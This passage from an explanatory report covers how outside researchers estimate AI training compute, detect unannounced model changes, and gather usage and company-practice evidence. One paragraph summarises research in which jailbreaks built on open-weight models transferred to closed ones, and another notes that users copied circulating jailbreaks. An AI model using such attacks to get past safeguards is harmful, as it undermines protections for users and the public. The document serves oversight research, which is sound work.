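combined factor = exp(√((ln 1.6)² + (ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.3)²)) ≈ 1.9

This narrows the range to between 3.2 × 10²⁵ and 1.1 × 10²⁶, which still includes the California threshold. The errors may not be independent, though. If the number of chips and the length of the run both came from one source who exaggerated, both figures would be too high.

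The number format could matter as much as all of this. An H100's peak speed doubles to 1,979 trillion operations per second in FP8, a less precise format. If the company had used FP8 at the same utilisation, the central estimate would be 1.2 × 10²⁶, above the California threshold.

Epoch gives each model in its database one of three confidence ratings, each of which corresponds to a 90 per cent confidence interval. We can tell from an estimate whether a model crossed a threshold only if the entire interval is on one side of the threshold.

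| Epoch's rating | Could be too high or too low by a factor of | Settles the 10²⁵ question if the estimate is | Settles the 10²⁶ question if the estimate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | Below 3.3 × 10²⁴ or above 3 × 10²⁵ | Below 3.3 × 10²⁵ or above 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Likely | 10 | Below 10²⁴ or above 10²⁶ | Below 10²⁵ or above 10²⁷ |
| Speculative | 31 | Below 3.2 × 10²³ or above 3.1 × 10²⁶ | Below 3.2 × 10²⁴ or above 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

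Grok 4's estimated training compute is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would put it above the EU threshold even if the estimate were speculative, but clearly above California's only if the estimate deserved the top confidence rating. The ratings can understate how reliable a compute estimate is, because Epoch bases them on the least certain of three values: compute, parameters and training dataset size.

An estimate can be useful even if it doesn't establish whether a model crossed a threshold. A regulator doesn't need proof before asking the company for its records, and a central estimate of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be a good reason to ask.

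### Evidence from data centres, chips and accounts

When a company discloses nothing about a training run, researchers can look at its computing resources. Satellite images can show when a data centre was built and how much cooling equipment it has, which suggests how much heat its chips produce. Applications for power connections or backup generators may include the site's expected electricity needs.

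Researchers can estimate how many chips a site could run from its electricity supply. Epoch estimates a training run's power draw by multiplying the number of chips by the power each one uses, then adjusting for the rest of the server (a factor of 1.82) and for cooling and other losses in the building (1.08 in 2025). An H100 uses 700 watts, or about 1,376 watts after these adjustments, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 73,000 of them. Researchers would also need to know which chips the site uses, because newer ones do more calculations for the same power.

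If all 73,000 chips worked on one model for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations, more than twice the California threshold. If only a tenth of them did, the total would be 2.2 × 10²⁵, well below the threshold, but the building and its electricity supply would look the same.

Companies divide their chips between running products for customers, training several models and testing ideas they may never use. Epoch AI concluded from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Epoch's Josh You explained in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that companies use a lot of compute to find out which training methods work best. The final model's training compute doesn't include these experiments, though they may contribute a great deal to its abilities.

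A training run can also extend beyond one site. Tootoonchian said that OpenAI had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single cluster had enough compute. Epoch expects no data centre to have meaningfully more capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, according to its posts collected in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, but a training run could exceed that capacity by using several sites. The capacity of the largest data centre therefore sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for the size of a company's largest model.

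Chip sales give a broader picture. Epoch AI tracks how many AI chips manufacturers sell, who owns them and, since September 2026, who uses them. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes Epoch's data on users, which covers five leading developers. Owners and users often differ because developers rent chips from cloud companies. For example, Epoch estimated that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026. Researchers can't tell from that figure alone how many went to training Google's own models and how many served its cloud customers.

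Official trade records can reveal chips that an estimate of Chinese companies' computing power would miss if it counted only legal sales. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled.

Evidence of this kind is better for estimating how much compute a company has than how much a particular model used. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. A government could use such a figure to judge which companies can train a very large model, but it would still need a company's records to enforce a threshold on a particular model. The figures also go out of date quickly, because the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months.

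### What counts as training compute

The formula of 6 operations per parameter per token estimates pre-training compute well, but it can miss much of the compute used in reinforcement learning. The model first has to generate attempts at a task, which takes about 2 operations per active parameter per token, even for attempts the developer discards.

Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on one trillion of them. The training takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP and the generation takes 2 × 10²⁴. An outsider who knew only how many tokens the model had trained on would miss more than three quarters of the total compute.

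Leaving post-training out of an estimate hardly mattered when it used about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. But Epoch cites an estimate that companies could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would match pre-training compute in eight months, and an estimate that left it out would miss half of the total. Epoch did not expect such rapid growth to last much more than a year.

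California's law counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. Epoch's database normally records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, so anyone comparing a model with the legal threshold may have to add the two figures. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify compute limits. These four would ban training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and one would also ban post-training above a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP.

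Synthetic data, which is training data generated by an AI model, raises a harder problem. A developer can train a large model and use its answers to teach a smaller one, which is called distillation. If the large model took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the small one took 8 × 10²⁴, the small model's own training compute is below both thresholds, even though much of its ability comes from the large one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation as one way a company could get around a threshold.

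The EU's AI Act counts synthetic data generation towards training compute, but its recital on the subject does not mention the compute used to train the model that generates the data. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which proposes strict limits on AI training, would count that compute. Under that rule, the small model would total 2.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP and exceed both thresholds.

Counting the larger model's compute makes it harder to avoid a threshold through distillation, but it could also place heavy duties on the developer of a weak model that learned from only a small sample of a strong model's answers. It would also make outside estimates harder, because an analyst would have to find out which models supplied the training data and estimate the compute of each, including any that the developer has not released.

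## Substitutes for missing model, usage and company data

An estimate of training compute reveals little about how a model works, what people use it for or how its developer makes decisions. When a developer withholds this information, researchers turn to the closest available substitutes, such as a model with public weights, conversations that users agreed to share, or documents that a company had to hand over in a lawsuit.

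### Open-weight models in place of closed ones

A researcher who needs white-box access to a closed model can study an open-weight model instead, as Goyal and colleagues did in their lie-detection experiments. The main worry is that the open-weight model is less capable than the closed one.

Epoch AI measured the gap between open-weight models and the best models of any kind with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This test is lenient because the open model had to come out ahead in only 5 per cent of the comparisons Epoch made by resampling the scores. When Epoch required the open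 model to have the higher central score, the gap grew to six months.

Epoch gives two reasons why even this may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers optimise more for the public ones. Epoch also can't score models that the leading companies haven't released.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier only for cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5,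 released almost seven months before it. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results.

The gap between open and closed models also depends on when it is measured. In April 2026, AISI measured some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it does not claim that open models will match them on the same schedule. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, was significantly less capable than the newest closed models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at 6 to 7 months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap grew.

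An open-weight model used in place of a closed one can match its scores and still behave differently. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues developed jailbreaks on open-weight models and tried them on closed ones. The jailbreaks worked almost nine times in ten on GPT-3.5 and about half the time on GPT-4, but only about 2 per cent of the time on Claude 2. One likely reason for the difference is that one of the open models was trained on ChatGPT conversations. A researcher who tested only OpenAI's models would have greatly overestimated how well such findings transfer.

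Closed products include parts that an open-weight substitute lacks, such as filters, hidden instructions and software tools. A researcher who fine-tunes an open-weight model until it answers dangerous questions learns about the model's training, but not whether a separate filter would have blocked the answers.

Findings from stand-in models are least likely to transfer to internal-only models. If a company used a model internally for three months before releasing it, a stand-in four months behind the public frontier would be about seven months behind what the company's staff were using. The conditions would also differ, and no university could easily have recreated those that led to the Hugging Face incident.

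Researchers can reduce these problems by repeating an experiment on open-weight models of several sizes from several developers. If an effect appears in all of them and is stronger in more capable models, it is more likely to appear in a closed model. Researchers can then use the result to make a prediction about the closed model's outputs and test it through the API.

### Detecting changes in a service

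An outsider without a company's update records can look for unannounced changes to the company's service by sending it the same questions at intervals and comparing the answers.

The simplest way to detect changes in a model is to repeat a benchmark. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and found large changes within months. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) cites their findings as a reason to monitor services continuously. But a changed score is easy to misread. In the 2023 study, GPT-4's score on recognising prime numbers fell sharply between March and June. The first version of the test contained only primes, and critics showed that the model had switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime". It may never have been able to do the task.

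In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) proposed a test that estimates whether two collections of text came from the same source, without needing to know the correct answers. They used it on companies that host open-weight models. To save money, such a company may store the weights less precisely without telling its customers, which can change the model's answers.

The test has four steps:

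- The auditor chooses a set of prompts and collects several answers to each from the service.
- She collects the same number of answers from a reference, such as the original weights running on her own computer with the same settings.
- She takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same character.
- She combines the average counts into a score:

score = average match between two reference answers + average match between two service answers − 2 × average match between a reference answer and a service answer

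Suppose, with invented numbers, that two reference answers match in 20 positions on average, two service answers in 30, and one of each in 18. The score is 20 + 30 − (2 × 18) = 14. If the service were running the original model, all three averages would be about 20 and the score would be close to zero. To see how far the score might be from zero by chance, the auditor draws both collections from the reference many times and calculates the score each time. If the service's score is higher than nearly all of these, she concludes that the service differs from the reference.

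In simulations with an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a 77 per cent chance of detecting a typical alteration. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (each one model offered by one company) in the summer of 2024, covering nine companies and four of Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint with two references at different levels of precision and flagged it only if it differed from both. They flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than $1. One company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

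This matters for research with stand-ins, because a researcher who can't run a large open-weight model may rent it from one of these companies and unknowingly study an altered version. An altered model isn't necessarily worse, since differences in the score were only moderately correlated with differences in accuracy on a coding test. The researchers disclosed a conflict of interest. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of Together AI's endpoints passed. The researchers did not share the work with any of the companies before publication, and they released their code so that others could repeat the tests.

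No outsider has the original weights of a closed model. An auditor can compare the service's current answers with ones she collected earlier, but she learns only whether something has changed since then.

Later methods made frequent checks much cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that compares, over time, the probabilities a model assigns to the first token of its answer. It estimates that checking a model hourly for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two replied that they couldn't share details and two didn't reply.

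The researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints and one on xAI's 14. This is weak evidence that frontier developers rarely change their models, because the researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms and looked only at the first token. The method can't distinguish a new model from a change in the hardware or software running the old one, and it works only if the company shows token probabilities, which makes it grey-box.

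*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) gets around that requirement. Its method uses very short prompts to which a model gives two different first tokens about equally often, because even a slight change to the model will usually make it consistently give one of them. In 23 days of daily checks, the researchers found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. The researchers chose cheap endpoints, so the results provide little evidence about flagship models.

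Interfaces can also leak facts about a model's design that its developer never meant to publish, as two separate research teams showed in 2024.

### Independent evidence about usage

WildChat is the best-known public alternative to the developers' own conversation logs. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a public website to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they collected more than a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. They removed names and other personal details before releasing the text.

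Anyone can therefore read the conversations, use them to study new questions and check how someone else classified them. The conversations show behaviour that a company might prefer not to publicise. At least one of two automated classifiers flagged 10.5 per cent of users' messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content, though only 3.7 per cent were flagged by both. Many users also copied jailbreaks circulating online.

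These percentages don't describe chatbot users in general. The website required no account, which probably attracted people who wanted anonymity. Its host, Hugging Face, is popular with programmers, and people shared the link on several Reddit forums. A few heavy users can also distort the counts. The most common jailbreak appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring such collections, shows a distinct cluster of WildChat conversations in which people wrote prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

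WildChat includes some people whom OpenAI's data would mostly miss. About 30 per cent of its users had IP addresses in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI doesn't officially offer ChatGPT. Coding made up 6.7 per cent of a sample of WildChat's English conversations. That is much closer to the programming share in OpenAI's usage study than in Anthropic's, although all three defined the category differently.

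Researchers still use the collection in 2026, although its models are long out of date. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) draws on 100,000 of the original English conversations, after excluding adversarial and explicit ones. Those exclusions suit a study of ordinary failures, but they make the sample useless for estimating how common misuse is. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used a later release, with conversations up to July 2025, to repeat an analysis of private logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. This is a good use of public data, because outsiders can check at least half of the work. But the paper found huge, irregular spikes in activity and left out all conversations from September 2024 onwards. It also treated findings about individual users with caution, because IP addresses don't reliably identify people.

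Surveys can reach people and businesses outside any one developer's customer base. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, in rotating groups, whether they use AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* that the share using AI rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to 5.4 per cent in February 2024. Because the survey covers businesses that use any company's AI or none, economists can calculate an adoption rate, which they can't do from a developer's logs.

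The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. The bureau originally asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", which might not include a manager who drafts emails with a chatbot. In late 2025 it asked instead about AI used in any business function, and the share of businesses reporting use rose from about a tenth to more than a sixth. Comparing figures from before and after the change would make adoption look much faster than it was. The person who fills in the form may also not know how employees use AI through their own accounts.

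Researchers need to observe people's work to learn whether AI makes them more productive. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied just over 5,000 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant gradually. By comparing agents who had the assistant with those who didn't yet, they estimated that it raised problems solved per hour by about 15 per cent, with larger gains for less experienced agents. They got the data from the company that employed the agents, so they didn't need the developer's logs.

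METR ran a randomised trial in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. This gap is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI helps them. The result applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR had difficulty repeating the trial with newer ones because some programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so leaving them out would make AI look less useful.

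The table compares what each source misses.

| Source | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|
| WildChat | People unwilling to publish their chats, business software built on an API, users of recent models |
| Census Bureau survey | Consumers, farms, businesses without employees, use that managers don't know about, the content of conversations |
| Field studies | Employers that refuse to take part, most occupations, people who won't work without AI |
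| OpenAI's study of ChatGPT | Business accounts, minors, people who opted out of training, users of other companies' products |
| Anthropic's Economic Index | Users of other companies' products and, in its first report, API customers |

None of these sources would be enough to estimate how often the public asks chatbots for medical advice, for example. WildChat's users are too unusual to represent the public, and the business survey doesn't cover such questions. A representative survey of the public could measure how many people ask for medical advice, and developers' logs could show what they ask. If a developer published a total and explained how it was calculated, researchers could use a survey to check whether it was plausible.

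### Evidence about company practice

Outsiders can survey a company's staff. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) surveyed experts at leading AI developers, universities and civil society groups. Of the 92 people invited, 51 responded. Almost all agreed that developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous abilities and allow outside audits. Respondents from the developers tended to agree with the proposed practices more than the others did. This gave policymakers evidence that people inside the companies would not find such rules unreasonable. But the survey covered opinions about what developers should do, not their actual practices, and someone may support audits while working for a company that refuses them.

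Court records can reveal what a company did, because a judge can order it to produce internal documents. Meta published the training compute of Llama 3 but not a list of its data sources. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright lawsuit by several authors, filings unsealed in January 2025 included an internal memo about LibGen, an online library of pirated books. According to the memo, Meta's AI team had received approval to use LibGen after raising the question with "MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg.

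Lawsuits like this one prompted Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) to measure how much of particular books open-weight models had memorised. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce short passages from it at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey, the figure was 0.13 per cent. The experiment shows how much the model retained, which the court record could not. But the experiment could not show where Meta got its books, which the court record helps establish, because passages from Harry Potter also appear all over the web.

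Financial filings are useful because companies face penalties for misleading investors. Epoch uses Nvidia's reported revenue to help estimate how many AI chips the company has sold. But a filing rarely contains the exact figure a researcher wants. If a company reported $30 billion in chip sales, it would have sold a million chips at an average price of $30,000, but only 750,000 at an average price of $40,000.

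Job ads can show which skills a company wants before it announces a product or policy. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2022) used American job ads posted online since 2010 to study AI's effect on hiring. Workplaces whose tasks suited AI advertised more AI jobs and hired fewer people for other roles, but there was no clear effect on whole occupations or industries. The same approach could show whether a frontier developer is recruiting safety staff. The ads would be a poor measure of the team's size, because a company may leave a post unfilled, advertise several jobs in one ad, or be replacing people who left.

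Leaks sometimes reveal practices that a company has forbidden people to discuss. In May 2024, *Vox* reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released former employees from them. The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, two groups that monitor technology companies, included the episode in *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a collection of evidence about how the company is run. Such agreements also matter for research that relies on former employees, since people who had signed might have kept quiet about problems.

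### Checking sources against one another

Whoever decides which part of the evidence outsiders see usually has an interest in the result, so a good check comes from a source that someone else controls.

| Evidence | Who decides what outsiders see | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | Employees who choose to answer | Written policies and records of what the company did |
| Court records | The opposing sides and the judge | The other side's filings, or tests on the model itself |
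| Financial filings | The company, within accounting rules | Filings by its suppliers, customers and investors |
| Job notices | The company | Later staff lists and accounts from people who worked there |
| Leaks | The person who leaks and the journalist | Original documents and the company's specific reply |

After Sam Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision on equity, *Vox* published company documents that contained similar powers and carried his signature. The documents gave readers evidence that did not depend on his memory or a former employee's, though his signature doesn't prove that he had read every clause.

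Several reports may also share one origin. Epoch based its estimate of OpenAI's research spending on articles in *The Information*, so an analyst who cites both has only one source. A researcher should trace both reports to the document or person they came from before counting the second as confirmation.

Sources can also appear to conflict because they cover different periods or define things differently. For example, a company that moved staff from other teams could truthfully say it had doubled its safety team in a year when it advertised few safety jobs. A researcher should find out whom the company counted as safety staff, and on what date, before concluding that it lied. If she still can't reconcile the sources, she should publish both figures rather than average them, because the average might not correspond to anything real.
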